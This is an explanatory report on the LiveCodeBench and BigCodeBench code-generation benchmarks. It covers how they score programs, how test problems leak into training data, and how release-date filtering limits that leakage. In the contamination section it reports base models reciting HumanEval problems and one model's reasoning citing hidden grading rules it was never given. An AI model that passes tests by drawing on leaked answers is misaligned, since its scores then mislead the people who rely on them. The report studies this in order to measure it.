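# LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench: splitting code-generation benchmarks by date and by difficulty

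## What LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench are

LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench are public benchmarks from 2024 that measure how well large language models write computer programs. Each consists of a set of problems and a procedure for scoring the answers. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests and stores the date of each contest. To avoid testing a model on problems whose answers it has already seen, an evaluator can score it only on problems that appeared after its training data ends. BigCodeBench is a set of practical Python tasks without dates. It has a harder subset, BigCodeBench-Hard, meant to exclude tasks so easy that every good model solves them.

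### How a program gets its verdict

In both benchmarks, a model writes a program from a problem statement, and a computer runs the program on a set of tests, each an input with its correct output. The program passes only if it gets every test right. Code style does not affect the result. The headline score, pass@1, is roughly the share of problems that a model solves with a single program. The harness is the software that prompts the model, extracts the code from its reply, runs the tests and computes the score.

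"Short Sort" is a very small example of a LiveCodeBench problem. It comes from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. Three cards lettered a, b and c lie in a row, and the program must decide whether swapping at most one pair can put them in the order abc. According to Codeforces' *A. Short Sort*, the input is a number from one to six, followed by that many rows of cards, and the program prints YES or NO for each row.

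The open-source toolkit EvalScope includes a harness for LiveCodeBench. According to EvalScope's *Live-Code-Bench*, the prompt consists of the problem statement and some instructions about format: read the input from the keyboard stream, print the answer, and put the code between two markers so that the harness can find it. A correct reply can be this short:

```python
t = int(input())
for _ in range(t):
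    row = input()
    misplaced = sum(x != y for x, y in zip(row, "abc"))
    print("YES" if misplaced <= 2 else "NO")
```

Counting the letters that are out of place solves the problem. A row one swap away from abc has exactly two. In bca and cab, all three are out of place, so one swap cannot fix them.

The harness now runs the program on five inputs. The first contains all six possible rows, and its correct output is YES, YES, YES, NO, NO, YES. The contest's organisers included this test as an example in the problem statement; the prompt leaves out the other four. A program that tried only swaps of neighbouring cards would get cba wrong, because that row needs its two end cards exchanged. It would pass the three tests that contain only abc but fail the other two, which include cba, and a program that fails any test is marked as failing.

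Short Sort's tests cover every possible row, but most problems have billions of possible inputs, so their tests cover only a small sample and a wrong program can pass. Programs must also finish within a time limit. EvalScope allows six seconds per test by default, while Codeforces allows one, so a program that needs three seconds would fail in the contest but pass in EvalScope.

People commonly call such tests "hidden", meaning only that the model does not get them in its prompt. Anyone can download the private tests from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, where a copy of LiveCodeBench includes them in compressed form beside each problem statement.

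### HumanEval and MBPP, the earlier standards

For several years the usual code-generation benchmarks were HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), both from 2021. HumanEval has 164 problems, each calling for a short, self-contained Python function. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, reports that copies of the HumanEval and MBPP problems had entered training data (known as contamination), that the problems were small and easy, and that some of the marking was unreliable. Some models' scores dropped by up to 8% on HumanEval+, a version with more tests. MBPP's creators had to issue a cleaned-up subset because some of the problem statements were ambiguous.

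Jain and colleagues also had evidence that models with good scores on HumanEval did not do as well on other problems. Models' scores on HumanEval+ and on the easy LiveCodeBench problems had a correlation of only 0.72. Closed commercial models and base models (those not further trained to follow instructions) scored about the same on both, while many openly available models with further training did well on HumanEval+ and much worse on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. The smallest instruction-trained model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with 1.3 billion parameters, solved 59.8% of HumanEval+ and 26.3% of the easy LiveCodeBench problems. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter model trailed OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo by 4.3 points on HumanEval+ and by 16.2 points on LiveCodeBench.

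This pattern does not prove that anyone trained on the HumanEval problems themselves. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of exercises in HumanEval's style would produce much the same gap, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the open models' training material lacked variety. Either way, a HumanEval score had become a poor guide to how a model would do on other programming problems. The conference version of *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists both HumanEval and MBPP as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish models.

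### LiveCodeBench: problems from contests

Contests are a good source of problems because they constantly supply new ones, and the thousands of people who attempt each problem soon notice if its statement is unclear. The LiveCodeBench team, from UC Berkeley, MIT and Cornell, wrote software that collects problems from three contest sites: LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The second version of the paper, from June 2024, has 511 problems: 267 from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and only nine from Codeforces. The team used so few from Codeforces because it found them considerably harder than the rest, and models of the time could solve few of them. Short Sort comes from Codeforces, so its source is unusual for the benchmark, though its format is typical.

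LiveCodeBench excludes problems whose statements contain images. It also excludes problems with more than one right answer, because its tests compare a program's output with a single stored answer and would mark some correct programs as wrong. Jain and colleagues note that about a quarter of the problems in CodeContests, an earlier collection, accept several outputs.

Good tests were harder to get than problems. AtCoder publishes the tests from its contests, and the team used those directly. For LeetCode problems, whose tests are not public, the team had GPT-4-Turbo write small programs that generate inputs, two that draw them at random and four that target awkward cases. The team then checked the inputs by running human solutions known to be correct. The 511-problem set averages 17 tests per problem. Tests made this way are probably weaker than a contest site's own, and for some recent problems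 the team added inputs that wrong submissions had failed on LeetCode.

LeetCode problems also come in a different format. Short Sort requires a whole program that reads input and prints output, while a LeetCode problem comes with starter code, a few opening lines that the model has to complete. For example, "Number of Senior Citizens", from May 2023, supplies the first line of a function, `countSeniors`, that takes a list of text strings and returns a whole number. The harness calls the function and checks what it returns.

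For each problem, LiveCodeBench includes the statement, the tests, a difficulty label and a release date, which is the date of the contest. The release date matters because a problem can only be in a model's training data if it became public before the training cutoff, the date after which the developer added nothing to that data. Some developers document the cutoff, but for other models outsiders have to estimate it. Short Sort was released in September 2023. It could have been in the training data of GPT-4o, which has a cutoff at the end of October 2023, but not in that of an early version of GPT-4-Turbo with a cutoff of April 2023.

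The stored dates are not always right. The dataset lists Short Sort under 21 August 2023, but mesanu (2023), one of the contest's organisers, announced the contest for 21 September. DeepSeek's coding models have an estimated cutoff of 30 August 2023, between those two dates, so an evaluator who trusts the listed date would exclude the problem as possibly familiar when it was new. This error is harmless in that it lets no old problem into the evaluation, though the evaluator loses a usable one.

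LiveCodeBench has grown through a series of releases, each of which keeps the earlier problems and adds newer ones. NVIDIA's *livecodebench*, the chip maker's documentation for a harness of its own, lists six:

| Release | Problems | Contests from May 2023 until |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | 400 | March 2024 |
| v2 | 511 | May 2024 |
| v3 | 612 | July 2024 |
| v4 | 713 | September 2024 |
| v5 | 880 | January 2025 |
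| v6 | 1,055 | April 2025 |

A LiveCodeBench score therefore means little without the release and date range the evaluator used. Growth of the public collection has also stalled. According to systems-analysis.ru, release_v6 was still the latest public release on 10 July 2026. Its newest problem dates from 6 April 2025, fifteen months earlier.

LiveCodeBench has four scenarios: code generation, self-repair, code execution, and test output prediction. In self-repair, the model gets its own failed program with an error report and tries to fix it. In code execution, it predicts what a given program will output. In test output prediction, it works out the correct output for an input from the problem statement alone. This report covers code generation, the scenario with the closest counterpart in BigCodeBench.

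### BigCodeBench: tasks built on libraries

Contest problems cover only one part of programming. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend starting with LiveCodeBench, then using other tests for particular uses. Much everyday programming consists of calling the right functions from libraries, with little puzzle-solving. Libraries are packages of ready-made code for jobs such as reading spreadsheets, drawing charts or sending data over a network.

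BigCodeBench tests that skill. It was released on 18 June 2024 by the BigCode Project, an open collaboration run by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. According to the project's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *bigcodebench*, the benchmark follows directly from HumanEval. The model still writes one function at a time, but with much more complex instructions and a wide range of function calls. The benchmark has 1,140 tasks, all in Python. According to EvalScope's *BigCodeBench*, they use 139 libraries and 723 different calls. Klu (2024), a software vendor's glossary, gives an average of 5.6 tests per task. That is about a third of LiveCodeBench's figure, but the two are not directly comparable because one BigCodeBench test can check several properties of a result.

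Task 9, from a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, is a fair example of the simpler tasks. The model has to write a function that takes a list of pairs, each a category name and a number, and turns it into a table with the columns "Category" and "Value". The function must then draw a bar chart of the table, titled "Category vs Value", and return both the table and the chart. The reference solution, six short lines long, builds the table with pandas, the standard Python library for tabular data, and draws the chart with two plotting libraries, matplotlib and seaborn. The chart is an object in memory, so the test code can read the height of each bar and compare the heights with the input numbers.

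Each BigCodeBench task has two versions. In the Complete version, the model continues a Python file that opens with the import lines, the function's name and a detailed docstring, the description programmers put at the top of a function. In the Instruct version, it gets a shorter request in plain language, like one a user might type to a chatbot, with the import lines and function name attached. In task 0, about averages over the orderings of a list, the docstring names the modules to use and includes a sample call, but the plain-language request does neither. The BigCodeBench leaderboard describes Complete as a test of whether models are good at coding, and Instruct as a test of whether they understand what a person wants. Both versions use the same reference solution and tests, so the gap between a model's two scores gives some idea of how much it depends on a detailed specification.

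The specifications also contain mistakes. In task 0, the description gives the default list as the numbers 1 to 10, but the code below it sets the default to 1 and 2. No model should lose points for this, because the test for the default case checks only that the result is a positive number.

BigCodeBench also needs a more capable test harness. Some tasks run shell scripts or download files from a server, and the tests for a task that runs a backup script replace the script with a stand-in. EvalScope requires a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do no damage, with more than 70 Python libraries installed. If a library is missing, a correct program that uses it fails.

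Short Sort and the bar chart test almost opposite skills. Short Sort uses no library, and a programmer who thinks to count the letters out of place has nearly solved it. The bar chart takes no insight, but someone who has never used pandas or seaborn would have to look things up to write it. The full benchmarks differ less sharply, since some BigCodeBench tasks involve real calculation and some LeetCode problems are mostly bookkeeping. Still, a model's BigCodeBench score is more useful to a developer who wants help with data analysis, and its LiveCodeBench score is more useful to one who needs new algorithms.

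## How test problems get into training data, and what that does to scores

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test problems, their solutions or close copies of either. A model that has seen a solution can reproduce it without being able to solve the problem, so its score overstates its ability. Researchers disagree about how close a copy must be to count as contamination. In the experiments below, the effect ranges from nothing measurable to almost the entire score.

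### From exact copies to similar problems

Short Sort, the problem about swapping cards, illustrates four ways training data can resemble a test problem. An exact copy contains the problem statement word for word, along with a working program. A rephrased copy describes the same task differently, such as with books on a shelf instead of cards, or in Russian. A near-duplicate is a different task that can be solved with the same idea. For example, counting the misplaced letters also shows whether one swap can sort a row of six letters. Finally, the training data may contain thousands of other easy contest problems, but not Short Sort or a variant of it.

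There is a strong case for rejecting scores that rest on rephrased copies of test problems, just as researchers reject scores that rest on exact copies. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained models on reworded test items and got scores at the level of GPT-4 on three benchmarks, including HumanEval. They concluded that developers should remove such items from training data.

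Researchers disagree mostly about whether training on similar problems counts as contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses "benchleaking" only for cases where a benchmark's own test examples enter training. It uses "benchmaxxing" for tuning a model towards a benchmark without those examples, for instance by generating similar problems. *When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) defines contamination more broadly, and treats training on one random half of a benchmark as contaminating the other half.

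Chai and colleagues also measured the difference by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a small open model, on general instruction data, with and without a small set of benchmark questions that each appeared three times. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects.

| Questions added to training | TruthfulQA accuracy, without and with them | MMLU accuracy, without and with them |
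|---|---|---|
| The test questions themselves | 28.7%, 97.6% | 45.1%, 89.2% |
| The same questions in different words | 24.9%, 97.1% | 43.4%, 87.5% |
| Other questions from the same benchmark | 26.9%, 86.1% | 40.6%, 47.5% |

Rewording made almost no difference. Training on other questions from the same benchmark added 7 points on MMLU but 59 on TruthfulQA. The model probably learned what kind of answer scores well on TruthfulQA, rather than becoming that much better at avoiding misconceptions. On a narrow benchmark, training on similar questions can distort a score nearly as much as a leak.

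Some such training is legitimate. Some benchmarks, including MBPP, come with a training set, and human contestants practise on old problems. Practice on contest problems is fair if the score is meant to describe how well a model solves contest problems, but it makes the score misleading as a measure of general programming ability. The problem is sharper with near-duplicates. Recognising a known technique is a real skill, but a test full of old techniques gives little evidence of how well a model solves problems that need new ones.

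### How the problems get in

Developers collect most pretraining text by crawling the web, where test sets are available in plain text. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of models for research on memorisation. The researchers wanted to add test questions to the training data in known amounts, so they first had to drop any question that already appeared word for word in their crawl.

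Solutions to the two coding benchmarks can get into training data in different ways. BigCodeBench's public dataset includes a reference solution beside each task's description, so a single downloaded file can contaminate all 1,140 tasks. LiveCodeBench's dataset has problem statements and tests but no solutions, though these are easy to find elsewhere. After a contest, the organisers often publish an editorial that explains each problem and usually includes a sample program, and contestants post their own programs on forums and in public code repositories. For LiveCodeBench's code execution scenario, Jain and colleagues gathered about 2,000 correct programs that users had submitted to LeetCode.

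Developers also add contest problems to training data on purpose, because clear statements and answers that a computer can check make them excellent training material. According to Jain and colleagues, the pretraining data for the open StarCoder2 models included competition problems, and the data for DeepSeek's models probably did too. Developers who do this aren't necessarily trying to cheat, but if the data includes problems that LiveCodeBench later uses as a test, the effect on the score is the same as if they were.

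After pretraining, developers train the model further on smaller sets of examples and tasks, a stage called post-training. Language models write many of these examples, and a model that has memorised HumanEval problems can reproduce them there unnoticed. Yang and colleagues ran their own detector over widely used training sets and found previously unreported contamination.

Some evidence suggests that hidden tests also leak during post-training. Qin and colleagues repeated an experiment by R40 Research on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for models that carry out tasks on a computer. They checked whether a model's reasoning mentioned grading rules it had never received. An automatic judge flagged 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, against 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. In one task, a four-part harmonisation, the model was asked for its instructions and listed the vocal ranges that the hidden tests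 check. This example is weak evidence by itself, because music textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices. The increase in flagged tasks between the two models is harder to explain by textbook knowledge.

### Models that recite the test

The same paper, from November 2026, has much stronger evidence about pretraining. Its method relies on the fact that base models continue whatever text they are given. Evaluators usually show such a model a few solved problems and then an unsolved one. The model writes a solution and then, unless stopped, another problem in the same format. Evaluation software normally cuts off the output after the first answer. Qin and colleagues removed the cut-off and compared the rest of the output with the benchmark's test set, excluding the problems already in the prompt.

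After solving problem 66 of HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, each with its reference solution. It even reproduced a typo from the original text of problem 67, "for examble". Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base did the same from an identical prompt. A model that writes out problems in their official order has probably trained on the dataset file itself, not only on solutions scattered around the web.

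Qin and colleagues counted a leak only when a single generated item contained the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not count paraphrases. For HumanEval, the item had to include the function's name, its full description and the whole reference program, so a different program that passed the tests did not count. Since there are many ways to write a correct program, a match with the reference is hard to explain by chance.

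One study tested four base models on 20 benchmarks, then recomputed each score with every leaked problem marked wrong. The recomputed score is called the Anti-Hack score.

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | HumanEval score, original and Anti-Hack | Average of 20 benchmarks, original and Anti-Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 100.0, 3.7 | 85.2, 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 98.8, 25.8 | 80.0, 75.0 |
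| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 88.7, 82.6 | 79.9, 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9.1% | 76.4, 67.8 | 78.0, 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, and Hy3 takes the lead. The leaks extend beyond code. ERNIE also recited 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA.

The Anti-Hack score penalizes recitation rather than estimating what ERNIE could solve without it. It counts every recited problem as a failure, though ERNIE would probably have solved some problems as easy as HumanEval's. The score also depends heavily on the reference programs used for matching. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval but different reference programs. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions but only 6.1% with the matching HumanEval+ program, so its Anti-Hack score there is 78.7, compared with 3.7 on HumanEval.

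The method can also overestimate or underestimate leakage. All four models seemed to leak between 12% and 15% of WinoGrande, a benchmark built from pairs of sentences that differ in one word. A model that sees one sentence can write the other without having seen it before, so Qin and colleagues don't treat those matches as leaks. A model may also have trained on a test set without reciting it under this prompt, so a result of zero doesn't prove that the training data was clean.

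For code, Qin and colleagues tested only HumanEval, MBPP and the extended version of each, not LiveCodeBench or BigCodeBench. Readers can't extrapolate from the HumanEval results to other benchmarks, because even the results on MBPP, which is just as old, were very different. ERNIE recited 9.2% of MBPP, MiMo recited 0.4%, and the other two models recited none.

### How much a score gains from exposure

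Reciting a problem shows that a model has been exposed to it, but not how much the exposure raised its score. To measure the gain, researchers train two versions of a model that differ only in the leaked material. Wei and colleagues did this for Hubble with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens (word fragments). One version trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with test questions and answers mixed in. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. All the inserted text, including book passages and biographies for other experiments, made up at most 0.08% of the training data.

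In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) reanalysed the published results. A single copy of a question raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, 16 copies by about 21 points, and 256 copies by 40.3 points. The clean twin scored about the same on all the groups of questions, so the heavily copied questions were not easier to begin with.

Training on part of a benchmark usually gave the Hubble models little or no improvement on the questions they had not seen. The effect of near-duplicates varied. On WinoGrande, the models did worse on the partner of a memorised sentence than on completely new sentences. On ELLie, where many questions share their first sentence, the contaminated models got more than half of the uncopied questions right, while the clean models got almost none.

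Most of the Hubble benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model only has to rate the right option slightly more likely than the others, whereas a program has to be written out in full. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to programming, which was to write complete solutions to the 5,000 competition problems in the MATH test set. They trained small models, of at most 344 million parameters, on between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole set. Scores stayed near those of models trained on no copies for up to ten copies, then jumped to the ceiling at around 100. The gains disappeared completely when the problems were reworded or given different numbers.

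Long solutions were harder to reproduce than short ones, because one wrong token can lead the model away from the memorised text. Reproduction also became harder with a higher temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable next token. With 1,000 copies in training, scores held steady up to a temperature of 0.56, but at 1 they fell to about a fortieth of their value at 0, the level of uncontaminated models. Jain and colleagues ran LiveCodeBench at 0.2, so their sampling would have done little to suppress memorised programs.

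None of these figures apply directly to a commercial model. Larger models memorise from fewer copies, which would increase memorisation. But the Hubble models memorised less when the same copies were spread through 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, and commercial models train on far more text than that. The experiments do show that the number of copies matters a lot, so a contest problem with one obscure solution online is a much smaller worry than a benchmark file with hundreds of mirrors.

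### What later training does to leaked material

Memorisation also depends on when the test questions appear in training. In one Hubble experiment, Wei and colleagues inserted the questions only during the first quarter of training, and the finished model showed no sign of having memorised them. Questions inserted in the last quarter were memorised more strongly than questions spread throughout. This suggests that models forget material that stops appearing in the training data.

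Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, give reason to doubt that the forgetting is complete. They continued the pretraining of four small open models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. For the contaminated versions, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items. Scores spiked when the models reached the test items, more sharply on MBPP than on GSM8K. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, the contaminated versions had almost no advantage over the clean ones.

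Kocyigit and Yildirim then gave both versions the same post-training, on data without any test items, and the gap came back. In most cases the contaminated models were more than 2 points ahead, and the largest difference was about 4 points. The models had apparently retained the leaked material in a form that an ordinary test did not reveal, and training on similar tasks made it usable again. Auditing only the base model could therefore miss contamination that affects the post-trained model people use.

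Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, widened the contaminated models' lead on the leaked benchmarks but not on GSMPlus and HumanEval, the uncontaminated tests of the same skills. After reinforcement learning, in which a model tries its own solutions and is rewarded for good ones, the contaminated models also led on the uncontaminated tests, though by a smaller margin. Some of their advantage was therefore real skill, perhaps because the leaked items were better training material than ordinary web text.

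These effects are small and the evidence is not conclusive. The error bars account for the limited number of test questions but not for chance differences between training runs, which can also amount to a point or two. Schaeffer and colleagues also found the opposite effect in models trained on more than ten copies of MATH. Fine-tuning those models on the benchmark's training set made the test solutions less probable, because the models forgot memorised text faster than they learned to solve problems. Fine-tuning did help models trained on fewer than ten copies. Kocyigit and Yildirim used five, so the two studies may not conflict.

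### Why filters miss rephrased problems

The usual defence is to search the training data for test problems and delete any matches. A simple filter looks for long runs of words that a training document shares with a test item. For longer texts, Wei and colleagues searched for passages half as long as the text they wanted to exclude. This method catches exact copies well. But if someone turns the cards in Short Sort into books and changes the sentence structure, the two versions may share no run longer than four or five words, even though the same program solves both. Renaming the variables in a solution can break up shared runs in the same way. Jain and colleagues point out that rewording can also defeat fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences.

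Shortening the required run of matching text doesn't solve the problem, because unrelated texts begin to match. Yang and colleagues give an example of two different MMLU questions with the same arrangement of answer options. Unrelated contest statements can also match, since hundreds of them describe their input in nearly identical phrases. A filter loose enough to catch the books would also delete many unrelated problems.

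A missed paraphrase of a test question seems to raise scores much more when the model sees it in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Chai and colleagues found that fine-tuning on reworded questions raised scores about as much as fine-tuning on the originals. Wei and colleagues pretrained Hubble models on paraphrases of MMLU questions, and the models still failed the original questions. The experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause, but they suggest that developers should worry most about paraphrases in post-training sets.

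Dropping every leaked problem wouldn't fully correct the score of a model that has trained on test items, because the remaining problems may not be representative of the original test. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard problems, and a model that has seen none of them can solve 40 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones, for a true score of 50%. If 30 of the hard problems leak and the model gets all of them right, its score rises to about 74%. Dropping those 30 lowers the score only to about 63%, because the remaining test is easier than the original. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this bias in simulations based on the Hubble models. The paper proposes that developers plant a few test items in the training data, in known numbers, to learn what memorisation looks like in their model. An evaluator can then replace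 the result on each suspect problem with a prediction of how the model would have done without training on test items. Outsiders can't do this for a model they did not train.

### What the HumanEval+ comparison shows

In 2024, Jain and colleagues found that many fine-tuned open models did well on HumanEval+ but much worse on the easy LiveCodeBench problems, where DeepSeek's smallest model scored less than half what it did on HumanEval+. The gap could come from contamination, from overfitting (training so heavily on one style of problem that the skill does not carry over to others), or from LiveCodeBench's contest problems being harder.

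Difficulty alone does not explain the pattern. If the easy contest problems were just harder than HumanEval+, every model should have scored lower on them, and the closed commercial models did not. Nor does difficulty readily explain why DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter instruction model and CodeQwen, another open model, beat Claude 3 Sonnet on HumanEval+ but trailed it by more than 20 points on the easy contest problems.

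The base models did not show this gap either, so it seems to have arisen in fine-tuning. If HumanEval had leaked mainly through web crawls, the base models should have shown the gap too, unless the leaked material had no visible effect until fine-tuning, as Kocyigit and Yildirim describe. However, Jain and colleagues gave base models a solved example in the prompt and gave the others only instructions, so some of the small fine-tuned models may have lost points because they misunderstood the required format.

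Overfitting is the simplest explanation, and the one Jain and colleagues favour, but it doesn't rule out contamination. Fine-tuning sets of the time contained many synthetic exercises in HumanEval's style, and some of those could have been rephrased HumanEval problems. The scores would look the same either way. Testing the models on reworded HumanEval problems might have helped to distinguish the two explanations, since rewording would hurt a model that had memorised the exact wording more than one that was merely good at that style. Release dates could not help, because all the HumanEval problems came out together, before any of these models finished training.

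## Separating training from test problems by release date

Developers can search their training data for leaked problems, but they will miss rephrased copies, and outsiders rarely have access to the data. LiveCodeBench includes each problem's release date, so an evaluator only needs to know when a model's training data ends to select problems released later.

### The argument and the rule

The date filter rests on four premises:

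1. A model cannot have trained on text that did not exist yet.
2. Neither the problem nor its solutions existed before the problem's release date, D.
3. Nothing entered the model's training data after its training cutoff, T.
4. During the test, the model has nothing to draw on except its training and the prompt.

If all four hold and D is later than T, the problem is new to the model. Jain and colleagues claim only that the model "has not encountered the exact problem". The model may or may not have seen older problems, so the evaluator leaves them out.

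The evaluator keeps a problem only if its release date D is later than the model's cutoff T. The remaining problems make up the model's clean window, which runs from the day after the cutoff to the benchmark's last problem. To compare several models, the evaluator keeps only problems released after the latest of their cutoffs.

The table uses two leading models of 2024, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, as examples. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2023 as the cutoff for Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-4o's is October 2023. The table sets each cutoff at the last day of the month and uses release_v6, whose last problem dates from 6 April 2025.

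| | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean window starts | 1 September 2023 | 1 November 2023 | 1 November 2023 |
| Clean window ends | 6 April 2025 | 6 April 2025 | 6 April 2025 |
| "Number of Senior Citizens" (May 2023) | drop | drop | drop |
| Short Sort (21 September 2023) | keep | drop | drop |
| Any problem from February 2025 | keep | keep | keep |

Claude 3 Opus loses two months of usable problems in the comparison because GPT-4o might have seen them. In practice, the software would drop Short Sort for both models, since the dataset dates it a month too early. Adding a single newer model can remove far more problems. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, has a cutoff of July 2025, so including it would leave no shared window.

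LiveCodeBench's harness saves the result for every problem, so evaluators can compute the score for any period by running one separate script, without running the model again. In the project's README, Jain and colleagues show how to reproduce their own setting by adding `--start_date 2023-09-01`. The team also built a web page where readers can change the start and end dates and see the updated scores.

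A later start date leaves fewer problems to test on. Of the 511 problems in the paper's second version, 349 date from September 2023 or later. According to systems-analysis.ru, the team estimated by resampling that scores on a set of that size vary by one to two percentage points by chance. This variation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of problems, so it would be about twice as large for a window with a quarter as many.

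### The falls of 2024

Jain and colleagues plotted scores by month and found that three developers' models did much worse on LeetCode problems released after a certain date. The largest drop was in DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model, which solved about 60% of the problems from May 2023 and about 0% of those from September, when, according to the paper, DeepSeek released its models. The instruction-tuned version also did much worse on problems released after August, in code generation, self-repair and code execution. DeepSeek's researchers had noticed higher scores on LeetCode contests from July and August and acknowledged that contamination was possible.

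GPT-4o's scores dropped on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, immediately after its stated training cutoff. Mistral's coding model, Codestral, had a pass@1 of 36.5% on problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% on those from February 2024 onwards.

Some of these cases are stronger than others. LeetCode supplied 235 problems over thirteen months, or about 18 a month, and a score of 60% on 18 problems has a standard error of up to 12 points. Chance could easily move a monthly score by ten points, but not from 60% to zero. Codestral's eight-point fall was measured over longer periods, so chance is less likely to explain it, but somewhat harder problems in 2024 could have caused it.

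On AtCoder, by contrast, all the models' scores stayed fairly level from month to month, with a possible exception in May and June 2023. The combined score for both sites would have shown a much smaller fall.

Several other models' scores did not change sharply on either site. This is expected for GPT-4-Turbo, because its cutoff is April 2023 and every LiveCodeBench problem is newer than that. The Claude 3 results are more informative because those models' cutoff, August 2023, falls within the period the benchmark covers, yet they did about as well on later problems as on earlier ones. A problem released before a model's cutoff may therefore inflate its score little or not at all, but the date filter still excludes it.

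For their main comparison, Jain and colleagues scored all models on problems from September 2023 onwards, a date they chose because of DeepSeek. That window starts two months too early for GPT-4o. In the results that systems-analysis.ru reproduces, GPT-4o leads an April 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo by 41.9% to 41.1%. This lead is smaller than the chance variation, and part of it could come from problems from September and October 2023 that GPT-4o had already seen.

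### Where the argument can fail

Splitting problems by release date assumes that a problem does not exist before its release and that the stored dates are correct. Neither assumption always holds. Contest authors and testers work on problems for weeks before a contest, and drafts can circulate privately. This is probably a small risk, because private drafts rarely end up in a web crawl. Errors in the stored dates are a more practical concern. A date that is too early, like Short Sort's, is harmless, but one that is too late can put a problem the model may have seen into the clean window.

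A model's training cutoff is usually less precise than a problem's release date, because developers tend to publish only a month, without saying whether they mean its first or last day. Zhang and Stadie treat published cutoffs as approximate, so in their work on forecasting they scored models only on questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after the cutoff. The same margin would exclude few problems from LiveCodeBench, which has grown by an average of about 46 problems a month.

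Some developers publish more than one cutoff date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff", both June 2026. Where the two differ, the filter should use the training data cutoff, because a model may have seen a contest editorial from the last few months before that date even if it knows little else about those months.

If a developer publishes no cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date. This is cautious because a developer must finish collecting training data before releasing the model, but it can exclude many usable problems. Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March 2024, seven months after their cutoff, so that rule would exclude seven months of problems. GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024, so using its release date would leave almost nothing of a problem set that ended that month. The release date is no longer a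 safe substitute if the developer later updates the model under the same name. Such updates are easier to check for in open models, because anyone can keep a copy of the original files.

Post-training is probably the most serious weakness of this method. A published cutoff may cover only the pretraining data, even though the developer later trained the model on newer examples. Zhang and Stadie note that an outcome from after the cutoff is certain to be unseen only if the model is frozen, with no later fine-tuning and no way to look things up. Recent contest problems are attractive material for post-training. A model pretrained on data up to June and post-trained on contest problems up to September has a true cutoff of September, even if its documentation lists an earlier date. If someone else fine-tunes an open model, the original developer's cutoff no longer applies to the result, and the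 evaluator has to use the date of the newest material from any stage.

Filtering by release date doesn't work if the model can search the web during the test, because it may find the contest's editorial however recent the problem is. This isn't a concern when an evaluator gives a model only the benchmark's prompt, but an evaluator testing a commercial product that searches automatically has to turn the search off. Tools that only run code don't necessarily cause this problem, though the score then measures the model together with its tools. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *USA*, tested small models that could run programs in a sandbox before answering. If a sandbox has no internet connection, the model can use it to check its work but not to look up a solution.

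A new problem can reuse an old idea. Filtering by release date cannot detect such near-duplicates, which are probably common in the beginner contests that supply LiveCodeBench's AtCoder problems.

### Training on earlier problems and testing on later ones

Researchers also use the release dates to divide the problems into a training set and a test set. This makes the date filter more reliable, at least for the training they do themselves, because they choose the training material and know its cutoff date.

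*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical split. The paper compares GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with a new method that rewards a model for producing a varied set of answers. The training data contained 24,269 programming problems, including 599 LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to July 2024. The test set was the 279 LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to February 2025, all of which are later than the LiveCodeBench problems in the training data.

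The split has two gaps. One, which Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge, is that it does not cover the pretraining of their starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2024. By the release-date rule, problems from October 2024 onwards count as uncontaminated for that model, so only those from August and September are in doubt.

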